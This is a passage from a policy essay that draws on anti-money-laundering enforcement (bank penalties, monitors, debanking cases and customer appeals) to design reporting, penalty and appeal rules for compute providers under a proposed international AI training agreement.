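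Military work is harder to cover because no major power is likely to tell a rival how its defense ministry uses each data center. But if military work were fully exempt, a government could move a forbidden training run to a military site. Reporting only the combined computing use of all military sites would reveal less and might still expose a sudden increase, but other states could not check that total through a reporting hub. They would need inspections or their own intelligence.

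### A network or a single international body

A single body would receive every provider's reports directly, and its greatest advantage is that it could add them up. Suppose a developer books 500 chips in Norway and 500 in Malaysia for just over twelve days, through two companies with the same owner, and manages to use them all for one training run, which is difficult. Each booking provides about half of the prohibited 10^24 operations. A central body that knew who owned both companies would see the total before the run began. In a network, the Norwegian unit would first need a reason to ask Malaysia, and if Malaysia took the full 30 business days to reply, the answer would arrive about a month after the run had finished.

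The stronger argument for a central body is that governments might not want to catch every violator. FinCEN wants to catch the Chicago dealer because he is hiding from his own government. Under an AI agreement, the violator could be a government or a company it favors, and its national unit could ignore a report. Having providers report directly to the central body would prevent this. The government could still order a provider to stop reporting, but other states might notice that the provider's regular reports had stopped.

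The best argument for a network is that states might join it. They could keep details of their companies and data centers at home and decide case by case what to release. The United States, Russia and Ukraine all belong to the Egmont Group. National laws can also require a provider to answer a unit's questions and, in some countries, let the unit halt a transaction. An international body would have to ask a government to do either.

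A central body would also be a very attractive target for spies, since its files would show who was using most of the world's large computers. Financial intelligence units already face this danger. On November 24, 2026, FinCEN disclosed that an intruder had gained access to some of its systems, and it took some offline (Trapnell 2026, *Treasury's financial crime unit hit by cyber intrusion*). It had not said whether the intruder took or altered any data (Otto 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*). A similar intrusion at a central AI hub could expose every participating country.

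A mixed design looks better than either. The provider would send its full report to the national unit and, at the same time, a short record to an international register. The record would contain only a code for the customer's owner, the country, the number and type of chips, and the dates. If the records for one code added up to more than the limit, the register's staff would ask the national units to identify the customer and explain the work. The register would still have the short record if a government ignored the full report, and someone who stole the register would not immediately learn the customers' names.

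The Egmont Group is moving slightly in this direction. It is developing a matching system for its secure network, and in January 2026 one of its working groups approved a project on joint analyses by several units. Its next strategic plan could require more systematic information exchange, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*.

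The mixed design would still fail if providers did not know who their customers were. A developer who put the Malaysian company in a cousin's name would get two different codes, and the register would show two unrelated customers. The design would also need a stronger penalty than Egmont's, which is losing access to other countries' reports. That hurts a government that wants to catch criminals, but one that is hiding its own training run may not miss the reports.

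## Penalties, monitors and personal liability

A bank that neglects its duties has more to lose than a financial intelligence unit that breaks the Egmont Group's rules. Authorities can fine the bank, restrict its growth or even revoke its license, and its executives can go to prison. But the authorities catch only some of these banks, often years later, so a bank concerned only with money might decide that compliance would cost more than the expected penalties.

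### The deterrence calculation

Economists usually analyze this choice with a condition from Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. A penalty deters a firm that cares only about money if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the violation.

Suppose a bank leaves 500 compliance jobs unfilled for two years. At $100,000 a year each, it saves $100 million. If it has a 2 percent chance of being caught, the expected cost of a $1 billion fine is $20 million, so the bank still expects to gain $80 million. The fine would have to exceed $5 billion for the bank to expect to lose money by breaking the rules. A chipmaker considering an illegal sale could make the same calculation.

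| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed to deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|
| 2% | More than $5 billion |
| 10% | More than $1 billion |
| 50% | More than $200 million |

Delay makes the required fine larger still. To a bank that discounts future money at 8 percent a year, $5 billion due in ten years is worth about $2.3 billion today, so the fine would have to be almost $11 billion.

Few banks could pay that. A bank with $3 billion in capital can't lose much more than $3 billion, however large the fine. Very large fines can also lead to defensive reporting, as in Takáts's model. Catching more violators is often more practical than raising fines. FinCEN, for example, offers awards to whistleblowers whose information leads to penalties above $1 million.

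Other punishments change this calculation. A bank that loses its license loses future profits as well as past gains. If it would have earned $1 billion a year from its US business for another ten years, a 2 percent chance of losing the license costs it $200 million on average, twice what it saved on staff. A limit on growth costs more each year until the bank fixes the problem, so the bank has a reason to fix it quickly. Prison punishes the responsible executive, whereas a corporate fine falls on shareholders, sometimes long after the executive has collected a bonus and left.

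### HSBC and deferred prosecution

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge but promise not to pursue it as long as the company admits the facts, pays a penalty and repairs its controls, often under an outside monitor. They drop the charge if the company complies for the agreed period. Otherwise, they can use its admissions against it in court.

HSBC signed a five-year agreement of this kind in December 2012. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank, much of it at its Mexican branches. HSBC paid about $1.92 billion, roughly five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and prosecutors charged none of its executives.

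HSBC could have lost its license to operate in the United States if it had been convicted. In 2016 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that the Justice Department's leaders had declined to follow their own money-laundering prosecutors' recommendation to charge the bank, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system. Losing a license is a severe enough punishment to deter almost any bank, but revoking a big bank's license would also hurt so many depositors and borrowers that the bank may doubt anyone would do it.

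The agreement ended on schedule in December 2017, and the department dropped the charges. A month later HSBC entered another deferred prosecution agreement, over currency trading. In 2021 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank £63.9 million for weak monitoring of transactions in Britain between 2010 and 2018, a period that includes all five years of the American agreement. The agreement may still have achieved something, since HSBC had old systems to replace in dozens of countries. But five years under threat of prosecution were not enough to get the bank to fix its transaction monitoring, one of its main duties, in its home market.

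### TD Bank and the asset cap

TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian group, got harsher treatment in October 2024. Attorney General Merrick Garland said the bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in customer activity, which let three money laundering networks use it, according to Banking Dive. Governance Intelligence reports that TD agreed to pay about $3 billion and entered a guilty plea. Its crimes included a conspiracy to run an inadequate AML program and not reporting cash transactions accurately.

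TD's guilty plea gave prosecutors the conviction they had not sought from HSBC. TD kept its license and its customers could still use their accounts, which suggests that prosecutors in 2012 may have overestimated the danger of convicting a large bank. However, TD's regulators settled with it on the same day as the plea, so there was no uncertainty about whether they would close the bank.

One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), added a $450 million penalty and a limit on the size of TD's US business. In OCC (2024), the agency's acting head blamed the bank's "persistent prioritization of growth over controls". The limit therefore targeted the bank's motive by barring its US banks from holding more than $434 billion in assets, mostly loans and securities, until regulators are satisfied with their controls.

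An asset cap costs a bank more the longer it lasts. Suppose a bank at the limit would otherwise have grown by 5 percent a year and earned 1 percent on its assets. The cap would reduce its annual profit by about $217 million after one year, $445 million after two and $1.2 billion after five. A bank can end a cap by repairing its controls, which would not reduce a fine.

TD seems to have taken the cap seriously. By the summer of 2025 it had cut its US assets by $48 billion, to $386 billion, to make room for more promising business, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*. American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation* reported that the bank spent $507 million on fixing its anti-money-laundering controls in its 2025 fiscal year and had completed most of the work. TD expected to spend about as much again in 2026, when the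 cap was still in force, which would bring the two-year cost to more than twice the OCC's fine.

Shrinking a bank also affects honest borrowers, since some of the reduction at TD came from loans. A cap can also last for years. The Federal Reserve imposed one on Wells Fargo in 2018, after the bank's staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, and did not lift it until June 2025.

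### Binance and its monitors

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, pleaded guilty to federal charges in November 2023. For years customers could trade with only an email address, and the company never filed a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). It also caused more than $898 million in trades between American users and users in Iran.

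Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion. It had made over $1.6 billion in profit from its American users, so by the deterrence condition the penalty would have been large enough only if Binance had expected at least a 37 percent chance of being caught. That figure is too low because it counts only those profits. The Attorney General said Binance became the largest exchange partly through its crimes, and a dominant position in a growing market may be worth much more than five years of American profits.

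The settlement also required Binance to accept two outside monitors. A monitor is usually a lawyer or consultant who is paid by the company but answers to the government. The monitor reads internal records, interviews staff, tests the controls, recommends changes and reports on whether the company makes them. One of Binance's monitors reports to the Justice Department under a three-year term and the other to FinCEN under a five-year term. The Treasury can also impose a suspended penalty of $150 million if Binance breaks its commitments.

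A monitor cannot block a transaction or punish anyone, so its effect depends largely on what the government does with its reports. *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* (Weiss, 2026) describes the Justice Department's declining interest in monitors. The department reportedly paused its monitorships in 2025 during an informal review, and in March of that year a judge granted its request to end the one at Glencore, a mining company. It also ended those at NatWest and the shipbuilder Austal USA, according to PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement*. By September 2025 Binance was negotiating to end its own monitorship.

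In early 2026, several outlets reported that Binance had fired internal investigators who had warned executives that more than $1 billion had flowed through the exchange to wallets linked to Iran. Binance said the firings had nothing to do with those findings. Senator Richard Blumenthal then wrote to the Justice Department to ask whether anyone had obstructed Binance's monitor and whether the department had discussed ending the monitorship early (Blumenthal 2026). In May, the Treasury asked Binance for records and interviews with employees.

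The department's monitor, due to leave in May 2027, was still in place in September, according to *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026). By then, federal prosecutors in Manhattan were investigating whether Binance had knowingly allowed trades that broke the sanctions on Iran. They had also sued to seize $61 million that they said came from Iranian oil sales and had passed through accounts at the exchange. They have charged neither Binance nor its staff, and the company denies wrongdoing. In October the head of the department's criminal division confirmed a review of whether Binance had kept to its 2023 settlement, according to *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (FintecDaily, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

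On December 1, International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) summarized a New York Times investigation of a Binance executive who had exchanged hundreds of thousands of dollars with users linked to suspected drug trafficking. Company records indicated that Binance knew of some suspicious transactions before it fired him. The Times found no evidence that he had faced criminal charges.

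Critics argue that monitors are expensive or don't work. The Binance case is some evidence that they don't work, but it is hard to judge from outside because the monitors have said nothing in public. They may have warned the government about the Iranian transfers long before newspapers reported them. Still, what the public knows about the transfers has come mainly from journalists, prosecutors and Binance's own investigators.

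### The American cases of 2026

Morrison Foerster finds that US enforcement in 2026 has concentrated on willful misconduct, particularly by repeat offenders. This matches the proposed rules that would excuse a bank's isolated mistakes. But the focus covers more than deliberate violations, because "willful" in civil cases under the Bank Secrecy Act also includes reckless disregard of a duty.

UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage, is a repeat offender. In 2018 it paid FinCEN $14.5 million, partly because its software did not adequately monitor transfers in foreign currencies. The firm said it would soon fix the problem but did not, and it failed to properly monitor more than 50,000 further transfers worth over $10 billion. FinCEN learned of this only through an investigation that followed a regulatory examination.

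On August 3, 2026, FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS, the largest ever on a broker-dealer under the Act. UBS admitted in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) that it had willfully broken the law. The total includes $48 million in fines from three other regulators, according to InvestmentNews' *UBS hit with $125 million in AML penalties* (2026). FinCEN will also waive up to $15 million to offset the firm's costs if UBS completes an independent review and carries out the recommendations. The waiver works a little like an asset cap because it rewards the firm for fixing its problems.

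In July 2026 the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information about customers of its Baltic subsidiaries. Haynes Boone's *New York DFS's $50 Million Swedbank Settlement* (2026) stresses that the penalty did not cover the suspected money laundering itself. The regulator found that Swedbank had given the impression it would search the subsidiaries' files and then deliberately left them out of its answer.

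The deterrence condition gives a reason to punish concealment separately. A bank that hides evidence reduces its chance of being caught, and if that chance falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, the fine needed to deter the original violation rises fivefold. But two other American investigations of Swedbank ended without action. The Securities and Exchange Commission closed one in September 2025, and the Justice Department closed the other in January 2026. Swedbank's shares rose by as much as 6.8 percent after the second announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Swedbank Surges After DOJ Closes Probe Without Enforcement* (2026).

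### Whether fines are a cost of doing business

Critics often say that banks treat AML fines as one more expense, and they can point to UBS and MoneyGram as examples. UBS put off fixing its problems for years after its 2018 fine, which was either too small or followed by too little checking. MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, signed a deferred prosecution agreement over fraud and money laundering in 2012, then agreed in 2018 to forfeit another $125 million after prosecutors found that it had broken the agreement.

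Repeat offenders make this case look stronger than it is, because a bank that reforms after its first fine doesn't make the news again. Broader studies reduce this bias, though not all of them measure compliance. Köster and Pelster, in *Financial penalties and bank performance* (2017), examined 671 penalties that 68 listed banks paid between 2007 and 2014 for many kinds of misconduct. Penalties were associated with lower profits before tax but not after tax, and with higher returns to shareholders. The misconduct may have earned more than it cost. Or investors may have already expected a fine and welcomed the end of the case, in which case the higher returns are little evidence of whether breaking the rules was profitable.

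The study of Italian banks described earlier found that banks reported more after inspections, which is evidence that they respond to enforcement. It also suggests that inspectors matter as much as the size of the fine. The UBS case fits this, since FinCEN discovered only years later that the bank had not made the repairs.

So the critics are probably right that a bank can pay a single fine without changing its behavior, but probably wrong about enforcement in general. TD has spent around a billion dollars on repairs in two years, with regulators deciding when it may grow again. However, TD is only one bank, and its guilty plea, monitor and more than $3 billion in penalties may also have prompted the spending.

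### Making individuals pay

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, admitted failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. He resigned as chief executive, agreed to pay a $50 million fine and served four months in prison in 2024. Because he is a billionaire, the prison term was probably a more serious punishment than the fine.

President Trump pardoned Binance founder Changpeng Zhao in October 2025, though the pardon does not appear to cover Binance itself (Weiss, 2025, *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao*). Trump had also pardoned the founders of BitMEX, another exchange that prosecutors said had failed to run an effective anti-money-laundering program. A pardon can't give back time already served, but it does affect how the next executive weighs the risk of prison. An executive who expects a 10 percent chance of conviction and, if convicted, an even chance of a pardon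 before prison would put the chance of serving a sentence at 5 percent.

Unlike Zhao, who owned his company and set its strategy, Thomas Haider was an employee. He was MoneyGram's chief compliance officer from 2003 to 2008, when thousands of customers complained that swindlers had tricked them into sending money through particular outlets. FinCEN accused him of failing to close outlets that his own staff had identified as suspicious, although he had the authority to do so. In December 2014 it fined him $1 million and asked a court to bar him from the industry.

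Haider argued that this part of the law allowed penalties only against companies. A federal judge in Minnesota disagreed in January 2016, which left other compliance officers exposed to similar cases. Haider settled in May 2017. He accepted responsibility for some of the failures and agreed to a $250,000 penalty and a three-year ban on compliance work at money-transfer businesses.

The UK tries to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Under its senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019, regulators must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. A bank must make one senior manager responsible for its controls against financial crime. If those controls fail, regulators can penalize that manager, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps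 to prevent the failure. Parliament had originally required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped that requirement before it took effect.

The regime has produced few large fines. The best-known was against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who paid about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. His case did not involve laundering, though protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of catching it. Managers may take more care because their names are on the documents, and that effect wouldn't show up in a count of fines. In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden.

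The main worry about personal liability is that it drives away good compliance officers. The New York City Bar Association made this argument in a 2020 report on compliance officers in finance. Suppose an officer earns $300,000 a year and thinks she has a 1 percent chance each year of a case like Haider's. The expected cost of a $250,000 penalty is only $2,500 a year. But if the case also cost her ten years' salary, her expected cost would rise by another $30,000 a year, and she might want about a tenth more pay to take the job. The risk is greatest at badly run firms, which need good officers most and would have to pay them the most extra.

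The argument that personal liability makes compliance officers leave is plausible, but the usual evidence for it is only that they say they are worried. FinCEN's case against Haider was also fairly narrow, because it concerned warnings from his own staff that he had the power to act on. An officer who recommends closing an outlet and is overruled by the sales department is in a much better position. The British approach handles that situation better than the American one because it can hold the executive who overruled her responsible.

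Liability can also change how officers behave if they stay. The officer at the Chicago bank gets no bonus when an innocent car wash keeps its account, but she could lose her career if the owner turns out to be a drug dealer. Closing the account may be her safest choice.

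## Account closures, secrecy and the customer's right to a hearing

If the Chicago bank closes the car wash's account, it acts on evidence about one customer. A bank might instead stop serving all car washes because they take in a lot of cash and cost too much to monitor, which regulators call de-risking. Or an official might hint that the bank should drop one car wash, whose owner has been putting up posters against the mayor.

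All three owners may get the same letter, which gives them 30 days to move their money and doesn't explain why. This makes the reasons for closures hard to study. Bits about Money's *Debanking (and Debunking?)* attributes a huge majority of involuntary closures to credit risk or operating costs, such as when a customer keeps overdrawing.

### Why customers get no reason and no appeal

Banks that close accounts without explanation do so partly because they are banned from revealing suspicious-activity reports. FinCEN and the bank regulators say that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. Banks are allowed to discuss the facts behind a report, but the ban still gives them a reason not to explain any closure. If a bank explained every closure except those that followed a report, a customer who got no explanation could guess that the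 bank had filed one.

Honest customers can't correct a mistake they don't know about. *Understanding Debanking* (Anthony, 2026) argues that each report still counts against them, because the bank risks a large fine if it keeps an account that turns out to be criminal. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* describes customers' complaints that they got no notice and often waited 30 to 60 days for their money. Some customers conclude that the bank disliked their politics or religion, which is an understandable guess when nobody will explain the closure.

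An American customer usually has no right to a hearing either. The Constitution's guarantee of due process normally requires a state to give notice and hear the driver's side before revoking a driver's license, but it doesn't bind private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania woman sued an electricity company that had cut off her power without a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against her, even though the state regulated the company heavily. A customer would probably have a weaker case against a bank with dozens of competitors, because it looks even less like part of the government.

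When the government makes the bank afraid to keep the car wash's account, the owner may therefore lose it without anyone having to prove anything. The government would have to defend the decision in court if it froze the account itself.

### Dropping a whole group

The Financial Conduct Authority's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found signs of de-risking in banks' files. The reasons for refusing or closing accounts included "non-specific financial crime concerns", such as a general worry about a group of customers or the cost of checking them. Charities said they struggled to answer banks' requests for information and to fit roles such as treasurer into the application forms.

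Banks often close the accounts of firms that send migrants' money home. According to Anthony, the OCC told a US bank to close the accounts of companies serving Somalia unless it could be reasonably sure where the money came from and how people used it. The bank decided that the extra monitoring was not worth the cost and closed the accounts in 2015. In Britain, Barclays decided in 2013 to drop most of its money-transfer clients, including Dahabshiil, which many Somali families relied on. Dahabshiil persuaded the High Court to order Barclays to keep its account open until a trial, and the two sides later settled. Few small firms could afford such a lawsuit.

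These closures can also weaken anti-money-laundering enforcement. A family in Minneapolis will still try to send money to a grandmother in Mogadishu. If the licensed money-transfer company has closed, they may give cash to a traveler instead, and no bank will monitor the transfer.

Muslim charities have also lost bank accounts. In a 2014 letter, HSBC told the Finsbury Park Mosque in London that serving it now fell outside the bank's "risk appetite". The FATF is partly responsible for the climate in which banks made such decisions, because until 2016 its Recommendation 8 described nonprofits as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse.

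Reports cited by Anthony found that Muslims in the United States were more than twice as likely as the general public to have problems with financial institutions. The problems arose disproportionately from international transfers and keyword-flagging software, so he thinks geography is a likelier cause than faith. That seems plausible, but a woman who loses her account because she supports her parents in Pakistan is harmed either way. The cause mainly affects her remedy, since a law against religious discrimination may not help if the bank would have treated any customer with the same payments the same way.

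A Christian charity working in Uganda also blamed religious discrimination when Bank of America closed its accounts in 2023. It later emerged that one account served a debt-collection business that the charity had not told the bank about.

### Operation Choke Point and the Farage account

In 2013 the US Justice Department launched Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that helped fraudulent merchants take money from people's accounts. The reasoning, close to Kraakman's, was that such merchants need a bank.

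Critics say Operation Choke Point soon reached lawful businesses, including payday lenders, pawn shops and gun shops. Anthony emphasizes "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank. At one point the FDIC named 30 categories of business, most of them legal, as higher risk. A bank could infer that serving these businesses would bring tougher inspections, so no official had to order a closure.

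Defenders reply that the operation targeted fraud and that no agency banned banks from serving a lawful trade. Payday lenders sued the regulators, arguing that officials had damaged their standing with banks without due process. When the FDIC settled in 2019, it acknowledged that some employees had treated payday lenders in ways inconsistent with its policies. The critics were therefore at least partly right, although the settlement does not show how many accounts banks closed because of official pressure.

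The best-known British case involved no such pressure. In 2023 Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, closed the account of Nigel Farage, the former leader of the UK Independence Party. The BBC reported that he had fallen below the bank's wealth threshold. Farage then used data-protection law to obtain his file, which showed that a committee had also discussed whether his public views fitted the bank's values. NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, resigned after admitting that she had discussed his account with a BBC journalist. A law firm hired by NatWest later concluded that the decision was lawful and made mainly for commercial reasons, but that concern about his public statements had supported it.

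Farage learned this only because he had a legal right to see the file. His closure would probably be recorded as commercial in a count of closures by main reason, and most of the British evidence on political closures comes from such counts.

### What US regulators found after the 2025 order

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on fair banking. It directed regulators to identify banks whose policies encouraged closures or refusals based on political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities, according to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*.

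The OCC examined the nine largest national banks and listed nine sectors whose access to services the banks had restricted between 2020 and 2023, including Arctic oil, coal, firearms, private prisons, tobacco and adult entertainment (OCC, 2025). A restriction could mean a ban on certain loans or just an extra layer of approval. The banks often gave their reputation as the reason, though many attributed their limits on crypto businesses to financial crime.

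The final report followed in October 2026, after the OCC had reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, describes several of its cases:

- PNC declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners.
- Capital One turned away groups supporting abortion rights, and also a gun-rights organization.
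- JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused commercial services to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to its politics from internal records.

In a less clear case, TD Bank raised concerns about the views of an anti-immigration group that wanted a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify.

The OCC could not say how common such decisions were. It accepted that AML duties can justify refusing a customer, but warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". JPMorgan Chase said that it prohibits political discrimination and has improved its practices. It agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made banks too cautious.

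The Comptroller of the Currency, Jonathan Gould, called the evidence of debanking "irrefutable", according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). That description is fair for the best-documented cases but not for the claim that the practice was widespread. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) reports that experts suspected political motives behind the findings. The president also has a personal interest, because he sued JPMorgan Chase in January 2026 for allegedly closing his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denies. The OCC's preliminary findings did not examine whether regulators themselves had pressed banks to restrict industries such as crypto, an omission bankers had complained about earlier (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

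The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which handles complaints about banks, has also begun to act against the nine banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Banks now face official pressure to keep customers whom an earlier administration might have encouraged them to drop. Bank of America tried to revive its relationship with a private-prison company after Trump returned to office, although the OCC found little change in the risk to the bank's reputation.

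### How often closures are political

Complaint figures suggest that political closures are rare. Reuters searched 8,361 detailed complaints about closed accounts that the CFPB had received since 2012. Only 35, or 0.4 percent, contained "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian", and none of the 35 offered proof, according to Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025). But a customer who never learns why a bank closed his account can't complain about the real reason, and a Muslim customer might not have used any of the four words.

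Britain has better data because its regulator, the FCA, asked the firms. For *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), 34 banks and payment firms reported on the year to June 2023. The middle half of them closed between 0.2 and 3.4 percent of personal accounts and between 1 and 6.9 percent of business accounts. By far the most common reasons for refusing, suspending or closing an account were inactivity and concerns about financial crime. Firms initially attributed four cases and four complaints to political or other opinions. When the FCA checked, it found other primary reasons, mostly customers' behavior, such as racist language toward staff.

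A second FCA review, which included case files, also found no evidence of political closures. But some firms kept brief or unclear records, and some gave "other" as the reason for a large share of their decisions.

The American and British findings can be reconciled because the regulators examined different questions. The OCC searched internal documents for cases of bias, including refused loans, and found some. The FCA asked mainly why firms had refused or closed payment accounts. Together, the findings suggest that political decisions cause a small share of lost accounts and concern about financial crime causes a much larger share. No regulator in either country has published a reliable percentage for either cause.

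Anthony goes further and attributes most debanking to the government. He counts both direct orders and closures that banks make because AML rules have made a customer too expensive or too risky. It is reasonable to hold the government partly responsible for costs it created. But he relied on publicized cases rather than a representative sample, and published nine months before the OCC's final report. His view that political debanking is "almost nonexistent" now looks too strong.

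### When government pressure counts as government action

A customer who suspects that an official caused an account closure could argue that the Constitution binds the bank as it would the government. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that this argument normally requires proof that the state coerced the private decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's. The state's approval alone is not enough. A general duty to manage laundering risk would probably not meet this test, because the bank still decides which customers to keep.

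The customer can also sue the official, as the National Rifle Association (NRA) did in *NRA v. Vullo*. In 2018 Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, issued guidance telling banks and insurers to review their ties to the gun-rights group. She and the governor urged them to follow companies that had already cut those ties. The NRA also alleged that she had privately offered to be lenient with the insurer Lloyd's of London over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

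The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not coerce a company in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. Conduct is coercive if someone could reasonably understand it, in context, as a threat of government action for that purpose. Courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened and whether the official mentioned consequences.

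Under this test, the mayor could probably give a speech calling on banks to drop the car wash owner who put up the posters, but a bank examiner would probably break the law by privately telling a bank that its next inspection would go better without the owner's account.

The ruling in NRA v. Vullo gives customers only limited help. It protects speech, so a payday lender whose business an official dislikes would need a different argument. The customer also needs evidence of what the official told the bank. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

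Final rules that three US regulators issued in April and June 2026 restrict examiners more directly. They bar the regulators' staff from requiring or even encouraging a bank to drop a customer over political or religious views, protected speech or a lawful but disfavored business. Examiners also may not pursue the same concern under the name of compliance, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. But they still have to ask about money laundering, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether a question about a gun shop's cash is genuine or a pretext.

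### Remedies for bank customers

People in the UK have no general right to a bank account, but the nine largest providers must offer a basic one to eligible people who can't get another. They can refuse only on a few grounds, which include financial crime but not reputation. These accounts have no fees and no overdraft, and about 7.4 million were open in June 2023. UK businesses and charities have no equivalent right. France gives residents a right to an account and a quick appeal, and Belgium extends the right to businesses.

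The British government also decided to require banks to give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from 60, and to explain their decisions. The new rules cover contracts made from April 28, 2026, with exceptions for financial crime. A customer whom a bank wrongly suspects of money laundering may therefore get the least protection.

That customer can still go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that resolves complaints about financial firms. Its specialist team can consider sensitive material about suspected crime, and the service can order a bank to keep an account open or reopen it. This is probably the most useful British remedy, because somebody outside the bank can check the suspicion without revealing it to a possible criminal. The service is open to individuals, small businesses and small charities, but not to some of the larger charities that have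 trouble with banks.

American regulators have so far allowed banks to give customers an explanation but have not required it. According to the September 2026 statement by FinCEN and four other agencies, which created no new requirement, a bank may discuss the suspicious transactions with the customer and suggest what the customer could do about them. The agencies hoped that this would reassure customers about fair access.

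*Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* (Pratt, 2026) argues for mandatory explanations. The obvious objection is that a launderer would learn which of his payments had given him away, but the bank can already tell him that. If banks had to explain every closure, an explanation would reveal no more than the lack of one does now. The bank could name the suspicious payments without describing the software that found them.

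### A start-up refused compute

The same problem could arise if an AI agreement held compute providers responsible for their customers' actions. Suppose a start-up in Nairobi wants 500 chips for 20 days to train a weather model. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the job will take about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, just under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. At $2 per chip per hour, the start-up will pay $480,000, of which the provider might keep $48,000 as profit.

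The provider thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that the customer is secretly part of a larger, prohibited run, and that the penalty would be $10 million if so. The expected penalty of $50,000 is more than the profit from the customer, so the provider refuses. If it treats every similar customer this way, it will turn away 199 lawful customers for each violator.

The provider might also have refused because the start-up lied about its owners, or because an official disliked a researcher there who had criticized government policy. The start-up needs a quick procedure that can tell these cases apart, since it could run out of money before 90 days pass.

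| Protection | What the provider or reviewer would do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Answer a new request within five working days and give existing customers 30 days before ending service | The provider could stop a suspected prohibited run at once, but would have to preserve the customer's files |
| Reasons | Name the rule, missing document or doubtful fact | The provider would not reveal its detection methods or whether it had filed a report |
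| Internal review | Let the customer reply to an employee who did not make the decision, and answer within five working days | A suspended run would stay suspended |
| Outside appeal | Have an independent reviewer read the whole file, including any report, and decide within ten working days | The reviewer could hear secret evidence without the customer |

The two reviews would take about three weeks. The outside reviewer would need the power to order the provider to accept the job, perhaps with conditions such as closer monitoring. A provider that obeyed the order and met the conditions should not face a penalty if the customer later turned out to be a violator. Without that protection, one authority could punish the provider for refusing the job and another for accepting it.

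Two further rules could deal with de-risking and political pressure. The first would require providers to offer a modest amount of compute to anyone who passed an identity check, much as the largest British banks must offer a basic account. This would help a university researcher more than the start-up, whose job is close to the limit. Under the second, officials who wanted a provider to refuse a particular customer would have to ask in writing and send a copy to the outside reviewer, who would then know whether the refusal was the provider's own idea.

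Violators could use appeals to test the system, since a developer could submit several false applications and learn from the replies which documents a provider doubts. To reduce this risk, the reviewer could limit repeated appeals by connected companies, and a provider could say which fact it doubts without revealing how it checked. Some information would still leak, but without an appeal a provider would have little reason to reconsider a refusal that protects it from a fine.

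The agreement itself would have to guarantee these rights to foreign customers. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so *NRA v. Vullo* would probably not help a Kenyan company if an American official pressed an American cloud provider to drop it. The provider's home country could hear the appeal, since its authorities can enforce an order against the provider. But the Kenyan company should be able to file the appeal from Nairobi without hiring an American lawyer.

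## Does anti-money-laundering enforcement by banks work for what it costs?

Account closures and lost privacy would be easier to defend if bank checks stopped a lot of crime. Whether the checks work depends on what counts as success. In the Chicago case, success could mean that the government seized the dealer's money, or that detectives used the bank's report to find his supplier, even if the money had already left for Dubai. It could also mean that another dealer heard about the case and decided that laundering had become too risky, or only that the bank made every check the law requires.

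A bank can achieve any one of these without the others. For example, it can follow every rule without ever helping to catch anyone, or be careless and still file a report that helps investigators solve a case. Most figures in public debate concern seized money, which is probably the least informative of the four.

### How much criminal money governments seize

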